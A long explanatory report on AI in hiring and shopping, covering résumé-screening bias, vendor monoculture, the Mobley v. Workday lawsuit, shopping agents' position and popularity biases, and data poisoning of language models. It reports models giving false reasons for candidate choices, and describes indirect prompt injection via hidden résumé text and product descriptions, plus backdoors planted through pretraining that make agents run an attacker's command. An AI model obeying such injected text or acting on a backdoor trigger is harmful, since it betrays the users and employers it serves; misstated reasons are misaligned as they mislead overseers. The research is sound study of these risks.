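If people copy the advice they get, the tool's bias matters a great deal. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan, two of the researchers behind the experiment, had tested language models for bias in 2024. The models turn a text into a list of numbers, so that a computer can measure how similar two texts are. Wilson and Caliskan changed the names on résumés to signal race and gender, ranked the résumés by their similarity to a job description, and compared which ones ranked highest. They found bias by both race and gender, with larger gaps by race.

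Wilson and colleagues used the same method to set the moderate bias in their experiment, but used group memberships as well as names. White candidates took 61% to 84% of the places in the top tenth, depending on the type of job and the group they competed with.

Newer tests of a different kind of model point to the opposite bias. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested nine large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots. They gave the models pairs of equally qualified candidates and made them choose one from each pair. On average, the models picked white men least often, and women and Black candidates more often. GPT-5 chose almost evenly. For a sales job that required German, the gaps shrank or reversed.

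The researchers suspect that developers overcorrected when they trained their models to avoid discrimination. That is plausible, and something similar may have happened in Amsterdam after reweighting. But the two sets of results do not prove that the bias changed direction over time, because a program that measures similarity works differently from a chatbot that compares two candidates. An employer cannot assume which way a tool is biased and has to test the one it uses.

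Castleman and colleagues also tested whether the models could recognise the better candidate, which most bias audits don't do. They built pairs of résumés from real job advertisements and added or removed one, two or three relevant qualifications, so they knew which candidate was stronger. When the candidates differed by one qualification, GPT-5 picked the stronger one in 83% to 90% of pairs, depending on which model had written the résumés. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 87% to 93% of pairs, and the smaller GPT-4o mini in only 50% to 59%.

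When the models got it wrong, most usually declined to choose and rarely picked the weaker candidate. Declining is the safer mistake if a human then looks at both candidates, but many real systems have to produce a ranking. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The test was easier than real hiring, and average accuracy fell by nine percentage points on real résumés posted on Reddit.

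Asking the model for its reasons does not solve the problem. Castleman and colleagues found cases in which a model described two candidates as equally qualified and then gave a false reason for choosing one, such as better formatting when the formatting was much the same. A recruiter who read that explanation would wrongly think she understood the choice, whereas the tax authority's officials knew that nobody had given them a reason.

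### Applicants who write for the machine

Screening software can also favour a style of writing. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés people had written before generative AI became common. They had LLMs such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 produce new versions, then used the same models to judge them. Most of the models clearly favoured their own versions over the human ones, even after the researchers controlled for quality. Favouritism between models was less consistent. DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own résumés to those of other models, while GPT-4o showed no steady preference.

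The researchers then simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés. If 10% of the human-written résumés made the shortlist, about 12% to 16% of the AI-written ones would. The gap was largest in fields such as sales and accounting, and smaller in agriculture and the arts.

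A model that prefers résumés it wrote itself is biased towards an irrelevant feature, and an audit by race or sex could miss this completely. Applicants who guess which model an employer uses can exploit the bias by rewriting their résumés with it, without hacking anything or lying. Xu and colleagues tried instructing the model to ignore who or what had written the résumé, and combining its vote with those of smaller models that are worse at recognising their own writing. These remedies reduced the preference for AI-written résumés by 17% to 63%.

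An applicant can manipulate the model more directly by hiding text in a résumé, such as skills copied from the job advertisement or a sentence telling the model to rank this candidate first. The hidden instruction is an indirect prompt injection, and the applicant needs no access to the employer's systems because the employer has asked for the file.

Castleman and colleagues cite a New York Times report from October 2025 on applicants trying to trick the AI that scans their résumés. A press report can show that people try this, but not how many do or how often they succeed. The résumé audits don't provide those figures either, because they measured how models respond to ordinary text. There are better measurements for shopping, where researchers have tested persuasive cues on models that recommend products.

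Whether hidden text works should depend on the software. A program that only counts matching skills might give a résumé a higher score for hidden keywords, but it cannot follow hidden instructions. An LLM could respond to both, unless the employer removes invisible text first. Recruiters could catch the trick by reading the extracted text instead of the formatted page, but only for the résumés they check.

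### One vendor, many employers

Most audits test models on invented applicants because vendors rarely share their records. The Stanford-led study *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) used real records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all screened by models from one vendor, pymetrics.

Pymetrics assessed applicants through online games rather than résumés. The games measured traits such as risk-taking, trust and processing speed. For each client, the company trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in the Pymetrics database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and those below 0.5 got a "do not recommend". Each position drew an average of 2,404 applications, so a human was unlikely to look at these low-scoring applicants again.

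The researchers looked for *adverse impact*, a warning sign in US employment law. It occurs when one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. Across all applications, pymetrics passed this test. Its models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The company's own researchers had published similar results.

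Totals like these can hide discrimination in particular jobs. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each of two jobs. The model recommends 40 Black and 80 white applicants for the first job, and 80 Black and 40 white applicants for the second. The overall rate is 60% for both groups, but each job fails the four-fifths test because one group's rate is only half the other's.

Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately and found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions, which received about a quarter of all applications from Black people. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 14.7% of applications. Pymetrics had tried to remove bias from every model, and the games contained no obvious information about race.

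Adverse impact can prompt an investigation, but it does not prove that an employer broke the law. The researchers knew the race of only a minority of applicants and expect that they undercounted the problem. They recommend auditing each position separately. New York City requires bias audits of hiring software, but its official example appears to merge data from different positions and employers, the practice that hid the pymetrics disparities.

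The study also followed individuals from one employer to the next. There are two ways in which a single vendor can get the same person rejected at many companies:

- **The companies share a model.** The researchers found 42 models that served more than one employer. Pymetrics stored each applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days, so a person who applied to two of these employers within that time got the same score twice. Few applicants were in this position.
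- **The companies have different models that value similar things.** If several models give weight to risk-taking, a cautious player will score badly with all of them. She cannot improve her result by playing again because the vendor uses her old games.

Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If each decision were independent and had that chance of rejection, about 3% of people would be rejected from all four positions (0.418⁴) and only about 0.02% from all ten (0.418¹⁰). Because positions vary in how selective they are, the researchers also calculated a baseline from each position's own rejection rate. The share of people rejected from every position they applied to still exceeded this baseline at every number of applications.

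This does not show that the repeated rejections were mistakes. Someone unsuited to ten similar jobs should expect ten rejections, even from ten unconnected recruiters, and the researchers had no separate measure of applicants' ability. They compared their data with an earlier study of 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, in which rejections looked independent of one another. But the résumés in that study were designed to be equally appealing, which removed one of the main reasons employers might agree. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of a shared vendor from that of real differences between applicants.

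A simulation gives better evidence that rejected applicants could have been recommended for other positions. The researchers had 495 pymetrics models score 939 randomly sampled applicants. At least 52 models recommended each applicant. But if applicants applied only for positions connected with the ones they had actually applied for, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

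No single recruiter could have noticed or corrected this pattern, because each sees only the applicants to their own company. The applicant cannot see it either, because after ten rejections she does not know whether ten employers considered her or one vendor's software turned her down ten times.

### Recruiters who feel in charge

For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 US recruiting professionals in late 2025. Nearly all said that they made the decisions and that AI only helped with minor tasks, but their descriptions of their working day suggested otherwise.

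Some recruiters used AI to turn a conversation with a manager into a job description, a list of interview questions and a scoring guide. Others had it summarise interviews and passed the summary to the manager making the hiring decision. One said full transcripts were available but people very rarely checked them. Another said she could "almost blindly" move forward the 15% of applicants her AI agent had approved, but she still felt in control because she was responsible for what it did.

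That recruiter meets half of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition. She accepts that she must answer for the result, but she doesn't check enough to understand how the software reached it. She will also miss any good candidate among the 85% the agent did not approve unless she goes back to look. Even when a human reads every application, AI can affect the decision by defining what counts as a good answer before anyone applies.

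Many of the recruiters had little choice about using AI. Their managers set goals for its use, and applicants who used AI themselves sent far more applications, often for jobs they had no chance of getting. Some recruiters had become suspicious of any résumé that matched the advertisement too well, and relied instead on gut feeling and "culture fit", which earlier research has linked to bias. Polishing a résumé with AI may therefore help an applicant get past the software but hurt their chances with a recruiter.

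Surati and colleagues also interviewed recruiters who thought AI had made them fairer. One had not wanted to hire an applicant because a colleague already knew her, but changed her mind after ChatGPT shortlisted the applicant and she did well in a test. This may have been a good decision, but the AI's advice still influenced it. The interviews cannot show how common this is. The researchers contacted 560 people on LinkedIn to get 19 of their interviews, and relied on what recruiters remembered and were willing to admit. But recruiters had little reason to invent stories about not checking the software.

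### Mobley v. Workday

A US lawsuit may decide who is legally responsible for such tools. Derek Mobley says that employers using software from Workday, a large supplier of personnel systems, rejected him for more than 100 jobs, sometimes within hours. He sued Workday in 2023, claiming that its tools discriminate by race, age and disability, and the case now also covers sex. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), he argues that Workday acted as the employers' agent, meaning that it acted on their behalf. He does not claim that it was his prospective employer.

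In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the case continue on those of *disparate impact*, meaning practices that disadvantage a group, whether or not anyone intended it. In May 2025 she provisionally let people aged 40 or over join the age claim together, and more than 15,000 have joined. In July 2026 she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring such age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

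Workday denies the allegations. In a statement in The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*, it said that its tools assess only job qualifications and do not make hiring decisions, and that customers "maintain full control of their hiring processes". One of the disputed tools compares an applicant's skills with the job advertisement and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Recruiters can still interview someone with a "low" match, but Wilson and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that many would, although their study tested recommendations on small shortlists, not these labels.

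In September 2026 the applicants asked Lin to let them also sue as a class over race, sex, age and disability. They argue that Workday used the same basic screening system for all its customers, so one trial could settle whether the system discriminates, according to lawyers in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age group as well. According to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026), Workday argues that each customer sets up and uses the software differently, that employers make their own decisions, and that nobody has shown its tools assessed most of the applications.

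Both sides can use the pymetrics study. Its results varied widely between positions, which supports Workday's point that one answer may not fit every employer. But the researchers could find the pattern only because they had many employers' records, which an applicant suing alone would struggle to get. Many applicants do not know that an employer used AI, which experts suggest is one reason there are few lawsuits, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*.

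If Lin agrees with Workday about the age group, its members could still bring individual cases. As of mid-November 2026 she had not ruled on either request, and no court had decided whether the tools discriminate. The hearing on class certification is due in March 2027.

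## Shopping agents whose habits sellers can exploit

A recruiter given a biased shortlist still decides whom to interview, but a shopping agent picks the product itself, and its user may see only the result. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) describes how Amazon's Buy for Me completes purchases from outside shops on request and how Meta's Muse can research products and buy them once the user approves. Amazon's programme for outside shops lists more than 100 million products from over 400,000 merchants, and tens of millions of them are eligible for Buy for Me. Any merchant whose text an agent reads could try to use that text to manipulate the agent's choice.

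Sellers can exploit an agent's habits without breaking into any system. If an agent tends to buy products in the top row or products described as bestsellers, a seller can pay for a top-row spot or call its product a bestseller. Job applicants gain in the same way when they rewrite a résumé with the employer's own model. Sellers don't need to know about the bias, because they can see from sales figures which listings work.

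### A mock shop with shuffled shelves

To measure these habits, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop called ACES. They gave the agent a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four and told it to choose one that would suit a typical person, explain the choice and put the product in the basket. The products came from real Amazon listings in eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines.

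The researchers generated 500 versions of the page for each category, shuffling the products and changing their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They also tagged some products as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick", or with a warning that only a few were left. Because they assigned positions and tags at random, differences in quality could not explain why one position sold more than another.

The researchers then fitted a conditional logit, a statistical model that gives every product a score and turns the scores into probabilities:

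chance of choosing a product = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all eight products

Each feature raises or lowers the score. For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row added 1.224, which made a product about 3.4 times as likely to sell as the same product directly below (e^1.224 ≈ 3.4). The table applies the published estimates to eight identical products. An agent without position bias would choose each one 12.5% of the time.

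| Model | Top row's share | Best position | Worst position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77% | Top row, second column: 27% | Bottom row, first column: 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | Top row, first column: 37% | Bottom row, third column: 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% | Top row, third column: 20% | Bottom row, second column: 6% |

All three models favoured the top row, but their column preferences differed, so the best spot on the page depends on which model the customer uses. A seller who moved up a row could roughly double the price without losing sales if customers used Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, but could raise it by about 17% if they used Gemini 2.5 Flash.

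The shop's own endorsement had a large effect too. A product that sold 10% of the time without a tag sold 20% to 43% of the time as the "Overall Pick", depending on the model. A "Sponsored" tag reduced its share to 8% or 9%. The warning about low stock had no clear effect on two models and made Gemini slightly less likely to choose the product.

To check whether the models were simply misreading screenshots, Allouah and colleagues repeated the experiments using only a ranked list in JSON, a plain text format that programs use to exchange data. The position effects remained. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 now favoured the first product on the list, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third. Shops will therefore not remove the bias just by giving agents a data feed instead of a web page.

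The agents also sometimes failed to choose the better listing. When eight listings were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one of the lower-rated ones in 28.7% of trials and GPT-4.1 did so in about 15%.

ACES cannot show that agents shop worse than people, because it had no human shoppers for comparison and people also favour the top of a page. But people differ, so a trick that sways one shopper may fail on another. Affonso (2026) points out in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* that a trick that works on a popular model works on everyone who uses that model.

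### Descriptions written for the buyer's AI

The same researchers tested whether a seller could win sales by changing only a product's description. They recorded what each agent bought in 200 shuffled trials and picked one of the products that had sold. Then they showed a second AI the page and every product's share of sales, and asked it to rewrite that product's description without inventing features. Finally, they reran the same 200 trials.

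Sales did not change significantly in three quarters of the combinations of model and product category. In the rest, the product's share rose by 9 to 24 percentage points, with the largest gain for an iPhone case sold to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Some of these rewrites may have helped the buyer by mentioning useful features that the original descriptions left out. The experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of wording that merely matched the model's preferences. Also, only one seller at a time had a rewritten description, and some of the gains might have cancelled out if all eight had done it.

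### The first offer wins

The sellers in ACES cannot respond to a customer, but those in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) can. In this simulated market, built by Microsoft researchers, assistant agents buy for customers and service agents sell for Mexican restaurants or contractors. A customer might want crispy flautas at a place with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searches for businesses, sends them questions, receives priced proposals and pays for one. It is instructed to meet every requirement at the lowest price.

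The researchers tested two kinds of order, with very different results. For search results, they listed three identical businesses and changed only their order. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position almost equally often. A small model, Qwen3-4B, chose the business listed third 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors.

The order in which proposals arrived mattered far more. Agents accepted the first proposal in 60% to 100% of cases, and in most conditions they almost never accepted the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always accepted the first in some conditions. The paper's summary gives a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed, which is too high for at least one case. When hiring contractors, GPT-4.1 accepted 60% of first proposals and 13.3% of third ones, a ratio of 4.5.

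The difference probably arises because search results arrive together, while proposals arrive one at a time and the agent can pay before the next one comes. Taking the first acceptable offer is reasonable if later ones are no better. If a later offer is better, accepting the first costs the customer money, and the agent does not detect the loss because it has already paid.

Customers also did worse when their agents had more to choose from. In the restaurant market, raising the number of search results from three to a hundred cut the total benefit to customers by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists lead agents to contact more unsuitable businesses and then accept their early offers, but they did not isolate that cause.

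A restaurant can exploit this bias by answering faster. Doing so requires no false claims or hidden text, so a filter that looks for suspicious content would find nothing. The restaurant would also have more reason to spend money on faster replies than on better food.

### Popularity claims work better than scarcity

Sellers have long told people that a product is popular or nearly sold out. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested such claims on models asked to pick the best match for a shopper's request. One product met every requirement, and each of the others missed exactly one. The researchers added a sentence to one of the worse products and measured how much less often the model picked the right one. The table gives the change in percentage points.

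| Text added to a worse product | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of high sales | −24.0 | −24.5 | −19.5 | −18.5 |
| Flash sale or "Only 1 Left" | −2.5 | +0.5 | −18.0 | +0.5 |
| Command to choose this product | −46.0 | +4.5 | −8.5 | −1.5 |

Small changes in this table mean little, because Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy before anyone added a claim varied between 72% and 94% from one test to the next. But the popularity claims had a large effect on all four models, while the sales pitch affected only GPT-4o. The third row shows a simple form of indirect prompt injection, which had the largest effect of all on one model and almost none on two others.

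The worse products were only slightly worse than the better ones. When Tang and colleagues ran a similar test on job candidates with GPT-4o and doubled the gap between candidates, the added text no longer had any real effect. Claims like these mostly matter when the options are close in quality, which is common in a shop that sells thirty similar kettles.

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how much a claim costs the buyer in money, which a percentage of wins does not show. They showed a model two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added a sentence to one of them. Then they raised that product's price in steps until the model chose it only half the time. The extra price at that point is what the sentence is worth to the seller.

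When GPT-4o chose headphones, the sentence "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" was worth 12.9% of the price, or about $17 on a $130 pair. A recommendation by audio experts was worth 19.8%. "Only a few left in stock" was worth 1.6%, less than a neutral sentence. Scarcity was worth at most 2% for any model that responded to price and product information, and Claude Sonnet avoided the scarce product even at the same price. The researchers tried only one wording, but their result agrees with ACES, where low stock did not help sellers either.

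The value of a claim varied a good deal between models. The same bestseller sentence offset a price rise of 13.4% on Llama-3.3-70B and 1.8% on Claude Sonnet. These figures also depend on how sensitive a model is to price, since even a weak claim can offset a large price rise when price has little effect on the model's choices.

A true popularity claim may be useful to the buyer, because having 10,000 customers is some evidence that a product is decent. But the study also described one product as kept by 9 out of 10 buyers and another as returned by 1 out of 10. Both descriptions give the same information, yet GPT-4o would pay about 22% more for the first product. Llama-3.3-70B showed no preference.

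### A worked example

How far can position outweigh quality? Affonso built a calibrated simulation of a market with six sellers, a platform that ranks them and an agent that buys. No real language model took part. The agent gives each product a score:

U = 0.15*q* − 0.30*p* + *B*

Here *q* is quality, *p* is price and *B* is the sum of the agent's biases. Being listed in the top three adds 0.90 to *B*, and being listed first adds another 0.40, so the first product gets a bonus of 1.30. Suppose no other bias applies, and the platform lists the worst of the six products first and the best one fourth, where it gets no bonus.

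| | Best product, in fourth place | Worst product, in first place |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Price | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Score from quality and price | 0.135 − 0.147 = −0.012 | 0.030 − 0.096 = −0.066 |
| Position bonus | 0 | 1.30 |
| U | −0.012 | 1.234 |

On quality and price alone, the best product leads the worst by 0.054, but the worst product's position bonus is 24 times that lead. Under the same kind of formula as in ACES, the agent would buy the worst product about 78% of the time when choosing between the two. Affonso measures the buyer's benefit as quality minus price, which is 0.41 for the best product and −0.12 for the worst, so the agent's usual choice would leave its user worse off than buying nothing.

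The simulation probably exaggerates the problem. Affonso puts the range of scores from quality and price at about 0.15, but the six simulated sellers span only 0.054, so quality counts for even less than intended. The position bonus is based on the 77% share that the top row got in ACES, which is right for Claude Sonnet 4 but too high for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Signs of quality also had more influence on real agents. By the ACES estimates, a rating advantage of a quarter of a star was enough to offset the top row's advantage with Claude Sonnet 4 (1.224/4.913 ≈ 0.25).

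The simulation is more useful for showing who benefits from a bias. Affonso let the platform and the sellers learn by trial and error what earned them most. When only the sellers learned, and the platform kept ranking by quality, buyers did 9.6% better than in a fair market, because the better sellers earned more per sale and could spend more on their descriptions. When only the platform learned, it began to rank by what sellers paid, and buyers did 27.0% worse. When both learned, buyers did 37.1% worse. The platform and the sellers didn't need to collude, because both profited from the same weakness.

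### What the shopper could notice

The user of a shopping agent typically sees the product it chose, such as a fitness watch, and a reason for the choice. The watch works, and it may well have the good rating and fair price that the agent cited. But the user cannot tell from this that the agent would have bought a different watch if the shop had swapped the two watches' positions in its listings.

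That is a failure of tracking in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's sense, because the choice responds to something the user has no reason to care about. Researchers can detect it in a mock shop by repeating the choice with the products in another order, but a customer cannot rearrange a real shop. Asking the agent again will not help much if the page stays the same.

A user who must approve the purchase has the same difficulty, because the screen shows the $147 headphones but not the equally good pair at $130. The first-offer bias would be easier to expose, because the software already has a record of which offers the agent read. If the confirmation said that the agent had paid after reading one of three offers, the user would know to ask about the other two.

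### Do the remedies work?

Shuffling the options makes the shop fairer to sellers, because each product gets the good positions equally often. It does less for the individual buyer, whose agent still favours whatever comes first. Shuffling can also hide the bias from a tester. Buecheler and colleagues note that an agent that always picks the first of two products will choose each half the time under balanced ordering, and so appear indifferent. It would be better for the agent to choose several times, with the list in a different order each time, and buy the product it picks most often. This would take more computing, and it would not help against a popularity claim, which stays with the product wherever it is on the page. Nor would it stop an agent from paying before the second offer arrives. To prevent that, a marketplace would have to hold the offers back and deliver them together.

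Instructing agents to resist these biases has had mixed results. In ACES, telling agents to ignore position barely reduced the bias. Telling them to put price first made them more careful about price and reduced the influence of the "Overall Pick" tag, but some position bias remained. Tang and colleagues warned GPT-4o to watch for biased content, which reduced the damage done by popularity claims from 19.5 points to 8.5.

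Showing users the alternatives the agent rejected would let them overrule it. In Affonso's simulation, buyers who overrode half of all recommendations still lost 15.1%, compared with 37.1% when they accepted everything. However, someone who rejects half of the agent's suggestions doesn't save much time.

Guo and colleagues show in a theoretical model that the alternatives an assistant presents can also mislead buyers. The model has three products of high, middle and low quality, and assumes that buyers give too much weight to price or quality, whichever stands out in a comparison. A buyer who sees the best product next to the worst notices the difference in quality and buys the best. An AI assistant then replaces the worst product with the middle one, which is the second-best choice for this buyer. Now the difference in price stands out, and some buyers switch to the middle product even though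 the best one has become cheaper and would still suit them better. Buyers as a whole can gain even though those who switch lose. The assistant in this model ranks every product correctly, so the problem would remain even if developers removed all the biases that ACES found.

Better models have fixed some of these weaknesses but not others. In the shopping test, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 46 points to a command that did not hurt Gemini 3 Pro at all, but popularity claims worked equally well on both. Gemini 3 Pro also still lost 14 points to commands when it had to choose between academic papers. A model that resists manipulative text can still be impatient. In Microsoft's market, Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted practically every manipulative description, including fake awards and invented health scares, but it was also one of the two models that in some cases took the first offer every time.

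Position bias also persists. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on questions about invented facts. The agents had to search and decide which documents to open. The researchers swapped the order of two documents on the first page, one supporting the right answer and the other a wrong one. Putting the misleading document first increased wrong answers by 26 percentage points for Opus 5 and by 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the researchers gave the models all the evidence in full at the start, they found no effect of order for nine of the ten.

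Opus 5 often didn't open the right document, but it never gave the wrong answer when it did. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always opened it and still gave the wrong answer 69% of the time. Making an agent read more would therefore help Opus 5 but not GPT-5.6 Sol. These were factual questions, so the size of the effect may differ in a shop, but a shopping agent also has to decide which product pages to open. Microsoft's finding that good models ignore search order came from a test with identical businesses, where no choice could be wrong.

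An update can also move a bias without removing it. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official version, the model's bias in ACES shifted from the bottom row to the top. Sellers who had benefited from the old version would have lost sales immediately, even though neither their products nor what customers wanted had changed.

**Platform rules** could do the most to limit the effect of position, because the platform decides the order. In Affonso's simulation, sellers' tricks did not harm buyers as long as the ranking gave some weight to quality, and became very harmful only when the platform ranked purely by payment. Such a sharp threshold may be a product of the simulation, and real platforms would first have to agree on a measure of quality. They also earn money by selling the top row. Affonso therefore suggests making platforms liable when their design helps sellers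 exploit agents, and setting minimum standards for how well agents resist bias. Allouah and colleagues propose that developers or independent testers publish how each model responds to position, price and tags, so that shoppers could at least choose an agent whose habits they knew.

Popularity claims need a different rule because they work in any position. A shop knows how many of each product it has sold, so it could check a claim that 10,000 customers bought something before an agent reads it. This check would be harder for a product on another company's website, where services such as Buy for Me now send their agents.

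## Poisoned training data and what outsiders can see of a model

Someone who gets text into a model's training data can give the model new habits, whereas sellers who exploit a shopping agent rely on habits it already has. Developers train language models on huge collections of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. *Data poisoning* means planting text there to change how the finished model behaves. The change may be a bias, such as a preference for one brand, or a backdoor that stays hidden until its trigger appears.

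A backdoor that makes a chatbot write nonsense wastes a few minutes of the user's time, but one that makes an agent run a stranger's command could give that stranger control of the user's computer.

### Why nobody can simply read the weights

A language model is mostly a file of *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. In ordinary software, a programmer who wanted to forward every invoice to a secret address would have to write a rule that a reviewer could search for. Training instead spreads what a model learns over many weights, and each weight affects many unrelated outputs. Amsterdam's staff could see how much each input added to a Smart Check score, but a language model's file contains no comparable breakdown.

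The alternative is to run the model and watch what it does. This works for a bias that appears often, such as a preference for the top row of a shop, but works badly for a backdoor because the tester has to come across the trigger. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) describes test backdoors with triggers of three random words. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion such sequences, so a tester who tried a million every second would need about four years to try them all.

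### The 250 documents

Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, often 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so they seemed harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues, most of them from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic or the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

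The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, or weights. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. They randomly mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each poisoned document began like an ordinary one, followed by a trigger, which was a fixed string of characters, and then gibberish. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Writing gibberish is harmless, and they could measure it without further training.

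They counted an attack as successful if perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, it rose by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table shows what share of the training data that is.

| | Smallest model (600 million) | Largest model (13 billion) |
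|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Poisoned tokens | 420,000 | 420,000 |
| Poisoned share | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| One poisoned token in about | 29,000 | 620,000 |

If the attacker had needed to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 5,400 documents instead of 250. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which may make up for the extra clean text. The clean text also probably never contains the trigger, so the model learns nothing from it that conflicts with the poison.

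"Near-constant" is slightly stronger than three test amounts can support. The true threshold could be 120 documents for the smallest model and 240 for the largest, and the results would look the same. However, the backdoors also took hold at similar points during training, especially in the runs with 500 documents, so a large difference in thresholds is unlikely.

In smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data. The researchers also poisoned the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so that it complied when the trigger appeared. Raising the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

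The main experiment is far from an attack on a commercial product. Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and a more complicated one might need more examples. The biggest commercial models are also much larger than 13 billion parameters. The researchers didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They also put the poisoned documents directly into the training data, which a real attacker cannot do.

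### Getting past the filters

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a stranger's comment on a website would end up in training data. To avoid posting on live sites, they took pages a web crawler had already collected, replaced real comments with poisoned ones, and ran the pages through the kind of filters developers use.

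They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those got through the filters. Multiplying the three rates means that an attempt to plant a comment on a page would get it into the training data about 0.13% of the time. At that rate, an attacker would have to try nearly 200,000 pages to get 250 comments in, which is practical if a program does the posting.

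This estimate probably overstates what an attacker could do, because it assumes that strangers can post on every page with comments. Many sites moderate comments or delete spam. But the filters offered little protection, since planted comments got through about as often as natural ones (5.5% compared with 7.2%).

Graf and colleagues then poisoned training data to create a bias instead of a backdoor. They trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus or the reverse, and the models became more likely to complete sentences in that company's favour. A seller who could do this would not need to have its product in the top row of the shop, because the customer's agent would already favour it.

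### Does later training remove the poison?

After *pretraining*, the first stage of training, developers train a model further on more carefully chosen examples. Graf and colleagues found that this weakened the brand bias, and more so in larger models. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%.

A backdoor in an agent proved harder to remove. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes models of three sizes that were pretrained on poisoned text, then trained on only clean data to become agents that operate a computer through typed commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice.

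They tried two kinds of trigger. A rare string of symbols works only if the attacker can put it somewhere the agent will read it. An ordinary string, such as a company's name in a file path, may already be on the victim's computer, in which case the attacker has nothing left to do once the agent is in use. The table shows the share of test requests for which the finished agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts.

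| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary trigger | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting an attack as successful if it works once in 32 attempts makes the rates look high, but it is a fair measure for an attacker who can wait. Without the trigger, the agents almost never produced the command. They also did as well on standard tests as unpoisoned agents, so a company that tested its model only for ability would not have noticed the poisoning.

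The attackers' share of these agents' training data was 0.1% of 100 billion tokens. That is 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as in the 250-document experiment. Hu and colleagues also tried 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 in the earlier experiment. At that rate, the attack on the largest model still worked some of the time.

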